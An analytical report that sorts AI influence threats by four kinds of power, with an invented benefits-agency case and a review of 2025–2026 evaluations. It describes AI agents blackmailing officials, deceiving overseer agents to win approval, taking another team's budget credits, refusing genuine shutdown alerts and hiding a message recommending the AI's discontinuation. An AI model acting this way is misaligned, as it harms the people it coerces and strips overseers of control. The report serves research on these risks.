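# Compulsory, institutional, structural and productive power in AI influence threats

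## The four kinds of power and where the distinction comes from

The political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall divided power into four kinds in *Power in International Politics* (2005): compulsory, institutional, structural and productive. Compulsory power is the direct control of one actor over another. Institutional power is indirect control through rules and procedures. Structural power lies in the relation between unequal positions, such as employer and worker. Productive power lies in the widely shared categories and norms that shape what people are and what they can imagine. They wrote for scholars of international relations, and their examples are states, corporations, international organisations and activist groups.

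The same division can classify influence threats from artificial intelligence. An influence threat is a description of how an AI system, or people working through one, could gain harmful power over others. An AI system could blackmail an engineer who is about to switch it off. It could also, without threatening anyone, become the tool that decides which applications a ministry official sees. A safety test that looks for threats made by the AI system would catch the first and miss the second. The holder, meaning whoever gains the power, may be the AI system itself, many copies of it, the company that developed it, its owner or an ordinary user.

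### Two questions, four kinds

Barnett and Duvall complained that their discipline had left the subject of power to realists, who explain world politics by the rivalry of states. Realists understood power as one state using its material resources to make another do something it does not want to do, and most introductory textbooks followed them. Rival schools mostly tried to show that power explained less than realists thought, rather than offering other conceptions of it. Neoliberals argued that states with common interests build international institutions that restrain powerful states. Barnett and Duvall replied that those institutions also preserve bargaining advantages that benefit some members and harm others, and that this too is power. They were writing after the American invasion of Iraq, when much of the debate was about military and economic strength, and they expected that focus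 to continue.

They define power more broadly, as the production, through social relations, of effects on how far actors can determine their own circumstances and fate. The definition does not mention force, states or intentions. It does require a social relation, so an earthquake has no power in this sense, even though it reduces what people can do with their lives.

Two questions about the social relation then generate the four kinds. The first is whether power works through interaction between actors who are already formed, or through constitution, which makes them the kind of actors they are, with particular capacities and interests. The second is whether the relation is direct, with an immediate and specific link between the parties, or diffuse, with effects that reach them at a distance through many intermediaries. Someone who points a gun and gives an order exercises power through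 direct interaction. Rules that settle who may speak in a debate exercise it through diffuse interaction.

| | Direct: an immediate, specific link | Diffuse: at a distance, through intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction** between already formed actors | **Compulsory power.** One actor controls the actions or circumstances of another. Example: a bombing campaign | **Institutional power.** Actors control distant others through rules, procedures, agendas and dispersed dependence. Example: rules that keep an issue off an agenda |
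| **Constitution** of actors as what they are | **Structural power.** Two positions make each other what they are and carry unequal capacities. Example: capital and labour | **Productive power.** Shared knowledge, categories and norms shape what people are and can imagine. Example: the category "rogue state" |

Neither question is about the type of effect. Barnett and Duvall stress that interaction can change how people understand themselves and that constitution can change how they behave. A change in someone's beliefs therefore does not by itself show which kind of power was at work. They also wanted the four kinds to be mutually exclusive, but they describe directness as a matter of degree, so borderline cases are open to dispute.

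Compulsory power is the closest of the four kinds to the everyday meaning of "power". It includes military force and a corporation's use of its capital to shape a poor country's economic policy. It also includes shaming, as when a non-governmental organisation embarrasses a government into changing its policy. The resource in that case is reputation, but the control is still direct.

Institutional power constrains people through an institution that the actor who benefits does not own. Barnett and Duvall's main example is control of the agenda. They said that international institutions at the time gave no place to collective responsibility for a livable wage, so the question never came to a vote. Rules can also outlast the purposes of those who wrote them and still favour one group decades later. But if one actor completely dominates an institution, Barnett and Duvall treat the institution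 as that actor's instrument and class the power as compulsory. They also class it as compulsory when an organisation acts in its own right, as the World Bank does when it deals with a borrowing country.

Structural power comes from the positions people hold in relation to each other, and no one has to act for it to operate. Capital and labour, for example, are positions that exist only in relation to each other, as are master and slave. The relation gives the two sides different capacities and usually different advantages. It also shapes what each side takes its interests to be, so people in the weaker position may come to accept the arrangement and help reproduce it.

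Productive power is the most diffuse. Categories such as "rogue", "civilised" or "democratic" state circulate through speeches, laws, scholarship and the press. No single speaker controls them, but what a government can do depends on which one it falls under. Barnett and Duvall also cite the categories "civilian" and "combatant" in humanitarian law. Assumptions about men and women shape both categories, which protect some people in a war and expose others to death. Unlike structural power, productive power does not require a pair of positions with one above the other, and it shapes both the advantaged and the disadvantaged.

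Barnett and Duvall also distinguish between the rows of the table. The upper row, compulsory and institutional power, concerns who governs, whereas the lower row, structural and productive power, concerns how people come to have the capacity to govern or the disposition to be governed. An investigator who looks only for a culprit will tend to find the kinds in the upper row.

### The earlier debate on the "faces" of power

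Political scientists had for decades divided power into "faces". In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl treated power as a relation between two actors, in which A has power to the extent that A can make B act differently from how B otherwise would. In a later study of New Haven, he looked for power in concrete decisions by asking who got a policy through or vetoed one. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method overlooks whoever keeps an issue from coming up. They pointed to a citizens' commission in New Haven that had never vetoed a proposal from the mayor, which Dahl took as evidence that it was virtually powerless. They wrote that the commission could just as well have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would have opposed. In 1974 Steven Lukes added a third face, the shaping of people's wants so that they have no grievance to raise. The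 fourth face comes from Michel Foucault, who in *The Subject and Power* described twenty years of his work as a history of how a culture turns human beings into subjects, for example through sciences that study people as speakers or labourers.

Barnett and Duvall acknowledge that their four kinds resemble these four faces, but they object to how the list of faces came about. Each face was proposed to fill a gap in the one before, so each concerns a different question: who is exercising power, who has kept which issues off the agenda, whose objective interests suffer, or what kind of subject results. Because the faces don't divide power by a single criterion, one event can fit all four. Lukes's third face, the shaping of wants, also falls under two of Barnett and Duvall's kinds. They discuss it mainly under structural power, but they note that one actor may also deliberately alter another's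 beliefs, with brainwashing as the extreme case, and that this would be compulsory power. Their scheme has hard cases too, but it lets two people who disagree about a case identify whether they disagree about interaction and constitution or about directness.

### Intention, free persuasion and combined kinds

Dahl's early concept required that A intend the effect. Barnett and Duvall drop this requirement and suggest that compulsory power is best understood from the recipient's point of view. Civilians whom a bombing campaign kills by accident still experience the bomber's power. Bachrach and Baratz had made a similar point about local elites, who may dominate a town without knowing it because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. Guzzini (1993) had used the word "power" more narrowly, reserving it for agents and calling the remaining effects "governance".

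Barnett and Duvall's definition excludes free persuasion, in which one actor convinces another to change its beliefs or actions voluntarily. They call the result social causation rather than power. They also exclude joint action by mutual agreement, and they give two reasons for both exclusions. First, most scholars who study power want to know how effects work to the advantage of some and the disadvantage of others, and a concept that covered every effect would mean little more than "cause". Second, Barnett and Duvall believe that completely voluntary persuasion is rare, and that even those cases tend to have uneven effects when examined closely.

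They assert the second reason without giving a count, and it weakens the case for the exclusion. If persuasion that seems free usually has uneven effects, much of it may count as power after all. This matters in practice for AI systems because language models persuade people. Under this definition, an AI system exercises no power when it gives a user sound reasons that the user weighs and accepts. If it deceives the user, the persuasion isn't free, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Flattery and selective emphasis fall between these two cases and need a separate rule.

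The four kinds of power also work together. Barnett and Duvall reject the idea that one of them is basic and generates the rest, and they see no fixed order in which they appear. Their fullest illustration is the Global Compact, a United Nations scheme in which companies sign up to nine principles of good conduct. Although a small and poorly funded unit ran it, the scheme had institutional power because it set up new rules that could constrain corporations. It also made compulsory power possible, because companies that signed gave outside groups standing to comment on their behaviour, and those groups could then shame them. The scheme's architects hoped for productive power too. They wanted to create a new kind of actor, the "socially responsible corporation", which would keep to the principles because of how it saw itself. Structural power is absent from Barnett and Duvall's reading of the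 case, so a thorough analysis need not include all four kinds.

### From states to AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Today it is usually a language model with access to software tools. Agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) describes Moltbook, an internet forum for agents only that opened in January 2026. Some participants turned out to be humans posing as agents, but many of the exchanges were authentic.

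A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. In Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, for example, the threat is an AI system that chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it, or AI systems generally, to take over the world. Carlsmith also assumes that the choice is rational from the system's point of view, so the attempt must have some realistic chance of success. This is a reasonable way to isolate one danger, but it requires the intention that Barnett and Duvall left out.

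*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) is an evaluation, meaning a planned test of what an AI system can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity). It covers persuasion, deception and coercion between agents. In its coercion scenarios, agent A wants agent B's approval and is scored on its use of particular techniques. A may threaten B's role or record, threaten the career of a named human unless B gives way, or use a tool to impose an immediate penalty as a demonstration. All of these are nearly pure examples of compulsory power.

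Barnett and Duvall's theory is about states and people, and they do not discuss AI systems. Extending it is easy when a government or company uses an AI system to control others, because the holder of power is a familiar kind of actor and the system is one more resource. It is harder to treat the system itself as the holder, because compulsory and institutional power both presuppose an actor that does something to somebody. Dropping the requirement of intention helps, because one can ask how far a user's choices have come under a language model's control without settling whether the model means to dominate the user. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that agents ultimately exercise all power, but expects it to become less and less controversial to say that AI systems exercise power. Lazar argues that the kind of agency this takes is quite different from moral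 agency and does not imply that the system is conscious.

Published work on AI has so far used Lukes's three faces of power more than Barnett and Duvall's four kinds. The closest precedent is Srivastava and Bullock's *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024). It cites Barnett and Duvall on the varieties of power, but sorts the uses of AI by a version of Lukes's three faces, which it calls instrumental, structural and discursive. In this scheme, autonomous weapons give a government instrumental power, mass surveillance gives it structural power, and propaganda tailored to each citizen's susceptibilities gives it discursive power. Most of the holders of power in the paper are governments and companies, though it also considers autonomous AI agents as decision-makers. The word "structural" has different meanings in the two schemes. For Srivastava and Bullock it covers a firm whose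 market dominance lets it set agendas, which is closer to institutional power in Barnett and Duvall's table.

Other uses are narrower. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) draws on Barnett and Duvall to describe how authority and resources can shut people out of shared governance, but it is about the people who manage language data, not the power of AI systems. *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* sorts AI's effects into three levels that roughly follow Lukes, and the first is the displacement of everyday decisions.

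The most formal application is Oberman's (2026) *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which models an AI adviser that can only send messages. Oberman identifies Dahl's face of power with reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and Bachrach and Baratz's with a reduction in what the person could still secure no matter what the adviser said. The model leaves out Lukes's face, the change in what the person wants. In one case, which bears on intention, the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. This changes no outcome, but as reliance grows the person loses the ability to hold out if the advice turns bad. The model only partly matches Barnett and Duvall's categories because it has one adviser and one person with no institution between them. Oberman's second face is therefore still a direct relation, not institutional power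 in their sense.

AI may not fit the table in one respect. Barnett and Duvall describe structural and productive power as processes that no specific actor controls. In *Lecture I* (2024), on what he calls the algorithmic city, Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries, the systems that stand between people and shape how they interact, combine structural power with the power of a single agent. He sees them as discrete actors that can exercise structural power at scale in a relatively controlled way. If he is right, a diffuse kind of power can have an identifiable holder. For example, a developer that changes how its model describes a group of people changes that description for every user of the model at once.

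## How to sort a threat into one of the four kinds

A developer that changes how its model describes a group of people acts on users who already exist, which suggests interaction. It may also change what others take that group to be, which suggests constitution. Two careful readers could therefore put the case in different rows of the table. They are less likely to disagree if they ask the same questions in the same order and write down each answer. The two central questions below come from Barnett and Duvall, who offered a theory but no instructions for classifying cases. This report adds the practical tests attached to the questions.

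### The five steps

1. Name the holder and the affected party, as specifically as the description allows. "Claimants with an open appeal" is more useful than "society". If the description names no holder, write "none named" and go on, because structural and productive power often have none.

2. State in one sentence what the affected party can no longer do, or can do only at a higher price. If the sentence cannot be completed, the case may still be harmful, but it isn't a case of power. An AI system that gives a rude answer has behaved badly, yet the person can usually do everything they could do before.

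3. Ask whether formed actors are acting on each other or a relation is making them what they are. It helps to imagine that the relation ends tomorrow. If the affected party would still be the same kind of actor, with the same role and interests, the power worked through interaction. If the role or capacity makes sense only inside the relation, the power worked through constitution. The test misleads when an injury is permanent: someone disabled by a bomb does not recover when the bombing stops, but the bomber still acted on a person who was already formed.

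4. Ask whether the link is direct or diffuse. For interaction, it is diffuse if the effect arrives through a rule, market or procedure that applies to many people and that others help to carry out. A messenger or a piece of software in between does not make a link diffuse. For constitution, it is direct if the sorter can name two positions that define each other, and diffuse if a category circulates among many people without such a pair.

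5. Record a second kind if the case moves from one to another, and note the point at which it moves. The second kind needs its own answers to steps three and four. For counting, the main kind is the one that produces the loss written down at step two.

People who classify AI incidents already work in a similar order. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two coders recorded which people or organisations an incident summary mentioned, whom the incident harmed, and whether the nearest source of harm was human or technical. When a summary did not show whether harm had occurred, they imagined the worst case. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong. This is a reasonable way to judge severity, but it would distort a sorting by kind of power because the coders would be imagining the links that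 determine the kind, so a sorter should write "not stated" instead.

### Rules for the hard cases

If an AI company writes, changes and enforces the rules of its own platform, and nobody else involved in running the platform can alter or block a rule, its power is compulsory rather than institutional, because the rules are one actor's tool. Barnett and Duvall thought such complete control was rare, but they were writing about international bodies. It is probably more common on privately owned platforms, so anyone sorting a threat has to check who else could change the rules in practice.

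Dependence on a supplier is harder to sort, because the rule departs from common usage. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the power to shape the frameworks within which others operate, to control over AI infrastructure. Bosoer, in *Between retreat and return*, likewise writes of the "significant structural power" of Big Tech. Under the definitions used here, however, a customer who could leave a supplier at a high but bearable cost is subject to institutional power. The customer existed before the contract and would exist after it, with much the same purposes. The supplier's place in the market has made some of the customer's options more expensive, which fits what Barnett and Duvall call "dispersed dependence".

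Their treatment of Strange only partly supports this rule. They discuss her account of American influence over security, finance, production and knowledge under institutional power, but a footnote lists her among writers on structural power. They also note that direct dependence between two countries is compulsory power. By the same reasoning, a supplier that threatens to cut off one ministry unless it drops an inquiry exercises compulsory power, even though the ministry's general dependence on that supplier is institutional.

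Deceiving one target is compulsory power, because one formed actor works directly on another. An AI system that tells the same lie to a million users in private conversations still exercises compulsory power, on each user separately. The power becomes productive when people adopt the lie as a shared category and apply it to one another. Likewise, the developer who rewrites a description exercises compulsory power if the new description only misleads each reader, but productive power if it becomes the ordinary way to understand the group.

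Free persuasion falls outside all four kinds, but flattery and selective emphasis still need to be sorted. One workable rule is to ask whether the message would still have persuaded the target if the target had known how and why the AI system chose it. A sound argument usually passes this test, while flattery usually fails, and selective emphasis fails when the omitted facts would have changed the decision. Messages that fail go under compulsory power. Sorters have to guess what someone would have done, so they will sometimes disagree. The rule also applies only to single messages. A long run of honest advice can leave a person unable to decide alone, as in Oberman's model of an adviser, and that loss needs its own entry.

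Unintended effects count, because a claimant who loses a payment is in the same position whether or not anyone intended the loss. Intention still matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, so it should have a separate column in the record.

Omissions can also be exercises of power, whether compulsory or institutional. For example, Barnett and Duvall say that failing even to consider distributing medicine to people in dire need can be direct control. An AI system withholding one person's emergency payment is a compulsory case, while a procedure that keeps a whole class of requests from ever coming up is an institutional one.

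### One assistant in a benefits agency

In this invented case, an agency that pays disability benefits installs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads claim files, drafts decisions, sends email and arranges the caseworkers' daily queue. Four things then happen.

| What happens | What the affected party can no longer do | Interaction or constitution | Direct or diffuse | Kind |
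|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant threatens an official | The official cannot end the project without personal damage | Interaction | Direct | Compulsory |
| Its queue never reaches appeals | Claimants cannot get a decision reviewed | Interaction | Diffuse | Institutional |
| Caseworkers cannot decide without it | Caseworkers cannot reach their own judgement on a claim | Constitution | Direct | Structural |
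| Its label for claimants becomes how everyone sees them | Claimants cannot present themselves, or think of themselves, as able to work | Constitution | Diffuse | Productive |

A deputy director plans to shut the project down. The assistant has found emails suggesting that the deputy director approved a relative's claim, and it threatens to send them to the auditor unless the deputy director drops the plan. If the developer had instructed the assistant to do this, the developer would hold the power, but the kind of power would be the same.

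In the queue example, the assistant ranks cases by how quickly staff can close them, because the agency has a weekly target for closed cases. Appeals take longest, so they go to the bottom, and the week always ends before anyone opens one. Nobody has made a threat or refused an appeal, and perhaps nobody has noticed what is happening. The power is institutional because it works through a ranking rule, a target and limited working hours, any of which managers could still change. Either of two small changes would make it compulsory. The assistant could pin a single troublesome claimant's file to the bottom, or it could lock the managers out and take sole control of the queue.

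Three years later, new caseworkers have learned only to check the assistant's drafts, and their job description is to "approve recommendations". When the system fails for a day, they have nothing to approve and no practice in weighing medical evidence. The assistant's position as recommender and theirs as approver now define each other, with most of the capacity on the assistant's side. If experienced staff could pick up the files and decide as before, this would be ordinary dependence on a tool. The agency, however, could buy another product at some expense, so its dependence on the supplier is institutional. The contract therefore produces two entries, because the caseworkers and the agency lose different things.

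In its case summaries, the assistant describes some claimants as "low-readiness", meaning that their files contain few recent job applications. Staff start to use the label in meetings, and it then appears in the training manual and a local charity's leaflet. Some claimants begin to describe themselves that way and stop asking about retraining. By contrast, a false note that one named claimant had refused a job would be compulsory power, because it would deceive a particular caseworker.

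One entry can also lead to another. If the assistant starts to rank "low-readiness" claimants below the rest, the label's record gains institutional power as a second kind, dated from when the ranking changed. Caseworkers who can no longer judge a claim are also less likely to notice that the queue is wrong, so the structural entry may need institutional power added too. A sequence like this can start with something that is not a threat.

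### Checking whether two sorters agree

If the procedure works, two people who apply it separately should usually reach the same answer. Projects that classify AI incidents already run this check. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. The kinds of power describe how an effect comes about, so sorting threats by them is probably closer to the second, harder task.

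Suppose two sorters, A and B, classify the same 20 threats. The figures are invented. Rows show A's answers, columns show B's, and the diagonal cells show where they agree.

| | B: compulsory | B: institutional | B: structural | B: productive | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: compulsory** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **A: institutional** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **A: structural** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
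| **A: productive** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **B's total** | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 20 |

The two sorters agree on 14 of 20 threats, or 70%, but some of that agreement would occur even if their answers were unrelated. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an artificial example in which one observer says "no" to 80 of 100 cases and another says "no" to all 100 without looking at them. They agree 80% of the time. Similarly, if most threats on a list are compulsory, a sorter who labels every threat compulsory without reading it will agree often with a careful sorter.

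Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. The sorters' totals give the agreement expected by chance. A chose "compulsory" for 8 threats out of 20 and B for 7 out of 20, so unrelated answers would coincide on "compulsory" in 8/20 × 7/20 of cases, or 0.14. Adding the same product for the other three kinds gives

(8×7 + 5×5 + 4×3 + 3×5) / 400 = 108 / 400 = 0.27.

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

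(0.70 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.43 / 0.73 ≈ 0.59.

So the sorters covered about 59% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. On both scales that Bland reproduces, this is "moderate" agreement. But McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, a guide for health researchers, calls values from 0.40 to 0.59 "weak" and considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. If B moved one of the disputed threats from institutional to compulsory, to match A, kappa would rise to about 0.65, above McHugh's threshold.

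Twenty threats are too few for a firm verdict on how well the sorters agree. Bland's formula gives kappa a standard error of 0.14 here, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.86, or from "fair" to "very good" on one of Bland's scales. McHugh advises at least 30 comparisons, and also doubts kappa's correction for chance because it treats the sorters as if they had guessed on every item. It is therefore best to report the raw agreement, kappa and the full table together.

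Kappa also depends on how common each kind is. In Bland's simple model with two categories, two observers who are each right 90% of the time get a kappa of 0.64 if the categories are equally common. If one category covers 95% of the cases, the same observers get about 0.25. A low kappa on a list dominated by one kind is therefore weak evidence of careless sorting. One remedy is to add more of the rare kinds to the sample. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims on the agents' forum Moltbook, used this method. Strong claims made up only 5.7% of the posts, so the study filled half of a 100-post check with them. It warns that the resulting kappas do not describe the forum as a whole, and the same limit would apply to a list of threats sampled this way.

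That check, which used two language models as coders, also suggests where sorters will disagree. The models agreed substantially on whether a post claimed an identity, but only moderately when they had to infer an unstated norm or an unnamed out-group. On the final category, which combined four such judgements, kappa fell to 0.37. A sorter's final answer combines two judgements, so it makes sense to compute agreement on each.

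In the invented table, A and B agree on interaction or constitution for 19 of the 20 threats (kappa 0.89), but on direct or diffuse for only 14 (kappa 0.40). They disagree about directness in all six threats that they sort differently. In only one of these, which A called institutional and B called structural, do they also disagree about interaction or constitution. The overall kappa of 0.59 doesn't show this difference between the two questions. These sorters need a clearer rule about how much may stand between the holder and the affected party before the link becomes diffuse. More training on what "constitution" means would help them little.

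### What to do with the six disagreements

The sorters shouldn't settle their disagreements just by talking them through. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, describes a project in which a senior researcher and a medical illustrator coded patient interviews together, and the results tended to follow the senior researcher's reading. In other teams, members gave way on one item to win support on another. A political theorist and an engineer sorting AI threats together could easily defer or trade concessions in the same way.

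Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, recommends a more formal process. Each sorter explains their choice in writing, and a third person, who knows the subject but did not sort, reviews the explanations and decides. Here the third person would look for the first step where the two records differ. If A and B wrote different losses at step two, they were probably sorting different threats under one title, and the description needs rewriting. If they wrote the same loss but differed at step four, the rule for directness needs another sentence or an example. The third person logs the date, the change and the reason, and the sorters then repeat the work under the revised rule. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, whom Halpin cites, would have a new sorter do this, because the original sorters have already learned what the answer should be.

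None of this changes the measured reliability of the first round, which should still be reported as 0.59. A second round on new threats would show whether the revised rule helped. But a high kappa would show only that people apply the rules consistently. Two sorters who both file every supplier under structural power would agree perfectly and still depart from the definitions.

Some disagreements will remain because the threat is borderline. Those threats can stay on the list with both labels, and any count that includes them should be a range. In the invented table, 6 threats got the compulsory label from both sorters and 3 more got it from only one, so the count is 6 to 9. For structural power, it is 2 to 5.

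## Direct control by AI systems and the evidence for it

An AI system can gain compulsory power over someone by threatening them, as the invented benefits assistant threatened the deputy director. It can also do so by damaging a computer system they depend on, attacking their reputation, or deceiving them about a decision they are about to make. These acts target a particular person or organisation, unlike mass persuasion, which works on beliefs that many people share. Money, passwords, computing time and private information make such acts possible. Gathering these resources usually gives the system no power over anyone until it uses them, although a team loses something immediately if an agent takes its budget.

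Evidence for direct control by AI systems comes from capability tests, propensity tests and real events. In capability tests, researchers tell the system to influence someone. In propensity tests, they count how often it misbehaves without being asked to. Real events show that something can happen outside a test, but not how often.

### What agents can do when told to

*Inter-Agent Influence* reports the fullest capability results. In each of its five environments, one AI agent, A, tries to change what another, B, does. In three of them, B is an overseer that checks A's proposal against a data-protection policy, a code-review policy or a preregistered research plan, and every proposal has a flaw that gives B grounds to refuse. In the fourth, the agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. In the fifth, they are fellow researchers, and A tries to steer B's project in an unproductive direction.

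The researchers told A to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the outcomes with baseline runs without that instruction. In the first four environments, they ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times per arm, producing more than 52,000 usable transcripts. In the research environment, they tested only persuasion and aimed for 51 baseline runs and 102 persuasion runs for each pair of models.

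| What A was told to use | Rise in approval when A attempted it | Rise in approval from assigning the instruction | Negotiations that A won outright | Negotiations with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 points | 31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Persuasion | 17.7 points | 18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coercion | 15.0 points | 5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The increases in approval combine results from the three oversight environments. In the negotiations, A got its preferred time in only 2.7% of baseline runs. A got it much more often with persuasion and coercion, but so many negotiations failed that A gained little on average.

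The two measures of approval differ because models don't always follow their instructions. The higher figure for coercion covers only runs in which A attempted coercion and broke none of its other instructions. The lower figure covers every run with the coercion instruction, including refusals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its runs. If an attempt raised approval by 15 points but only four in ten agents made one, the average rise would be 6 points. For persuasion, the figure covering every run is the higher one, perhaps because of lying. The instruction forbade fabrication, but 57% of persuasion runs in the oversight environments contained a false claim, and only the figure covering every run includes them.

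Comparing runs by assignment is fairer because the researchers decided which runs received the instruction, while runs with a genuine attempt are a selected group. The researchers therefore used all the transcripts to make another estimate of the effect of attempts. It broadly agreed with the first for persuasion and deception, but for coercion it gave 9.5 points, or about 6 after a correction for one doubtful assumption, so the 15-point figure is probably too high. All of these estimates also include an advantage unrelated to A's skill, because baseline runs ended at B's first decision, whereas in the other runs A could continue after a refusal.

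The threats themselves probably had little effect. In rejections that followed a threat, B named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on the decision. When B approved, it never gave the threat as its reason. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in the oversight environments, yet it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98% of its runs. B may have accepted A's arguments. The researchers also suggest that the arguments let B yield to the threats without appearing to, as happens between people and between states.

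Deception is therefore the study's strongest evidence of compulsory power. Honest persuasion doesn't count as power under the definition, so the persuasion figure includes some influence that isn't power. In the research environment, persuasion raised the share of runs in which B changed direction by an average of 21.4 percentage points. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade a copy of itself, but several other attackers had little or no effect.

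All the targets were language models, so the results may not carry over to human reviewers. The researchers acknowledge that the coercion runs also gave A leverage that a well-designed oversight system would not allow.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested how models behave when they are not instructed to coerce anyone, in experiments that Lynch and colleagues published as *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers placed models in fictional companies and varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goals conflicted with the company's. Some models used blackmail and some leaked information. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the threats included exposing extramarital affairs, and Anthropic called the scenarios "contrived and extremely unlikely".

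These experiments showed that a model could arrive at blackmail by itself, but they are a poor guide to how often it would, or why. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, point out that Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to bring the behaviour out, which is common in this field because the behaviour is rare. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then find that it misbehaves less when they remove the threat. The drop might mean that the model was protecting itself, or equally that the researchers had tuned every other detail to the version with the threat, so that almost any change would have reduced the misbehaviour.

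Later models have behaved very differently from one another. In the coercion runs of *Inter-Agent Influence*, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats only 17 times in 2,221 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4 times in 2,240, although their instructions called for coercion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every oversight run. This is good evidence that the newer Claude models refuse to make threats on request. It doesn't show what they would do in the 2025 scenarios, where nobody asked for a threat and the model itself was at risk of being replaced.

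### How often agents overstep unasked

Two propensity tests from 2026 used ordinary computer work instead of dramatic corporate scenarios. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) made seven models the administrators of a Linux computer. Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. The model could complete each task within its instructions, but it also had chances to acquire extra privileges or resources, protect itself from shutdown, alter the system without permission or hide what it had done.

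A language model that judged the transcripts flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers upheld 40. Corrected rates ran from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of Gemini's rate seems to reflect confusion, because it had access to the names of later tasks, inferred what they involved and started on them. To test the judge, the researchers explicitly told Gemini to seek power in 40 runs. The judge flagged all 40, which shows that it can detect blatant cases. The count may still omit subtler ones, because the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks marked harmless and assumed that the rest were harmless.

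*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) mostly checked the state of the computer after each run instead of relying on judges. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as switching off a cost control that is about to end a training run. Ten models attempted every task in eight variants, three times each, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the variants, which account for about 18 of the 86 cases, based on the published differences. Excluding those variants gives a rate of 5.4%, so permitted shortcuts do not explain the result.

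Most of this behaviour consists of acquiring the means of power, but one task has an obvious victim. A team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the approval that finance rules require. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Whatever its motive, GLM-5.1 exercised compulsory power over the team whose credits it took.

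Refusing to stop is harder to judge. Azarm and colleagues sent some agents a security alert, with an authentication code, that ordered them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs. Claude's stated reason was that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message, so an attacker might have copied the code. A careful human administrator might have given the same reason. Azarm and colleagues scored the refusals separately from power-seeking, which seems right if the question is motive. But Barnett and Duvall's definition depends on the effect, and here the alert was genuine and the refusals defeated the operator's order.

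### What raises the rate

In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Vague rules raised the shortcut rate by 4.8 percentage points, and explicit permission raised it by 6.2. Telling the model that the task was critical had no effect, and adding that its own existence was at stake had almost none. Agents usually tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that stalled. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a policy reminder and an approved way to report that the task was blocked each cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

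A threat of termination didn't raise the rate in *SysAdmin* either. The judge flagged 14 tasks (2%) in the plain condition and 7 (1%) when the model had learned that a low pass rate would end its deployment. These counts are too small to show that threats make models behave better. Difficulty mattered more, with a rate of 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1% on those that took five or fewer.

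Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied such causes on a much larger scale. They independently varied 12 features of 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In a typical case of misconduct, the agent hid from a chief executive a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. This is compulsory power because the agent acts on one chosen decision, as it does when it pins one claimant's file to the bottom of a queue. These environments also needed adjustment before any misconduct appeared, so the researchers gave its absolute frequency little weight and reported how each feature changed the odds of misconduct. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

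Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that calculates how to achieve its goals. Examples are a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, a threat to replace it, and the chance that its action would succeed. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about how independently to act. Each group accounted for about half of the features' combined explanatory power, and strategic features did not become more important in more capable models. Giving the model a goal, or a conflict of goals, had among the strongest effects. Where either made a significant difference, it increased misconduct in 92% of cases.

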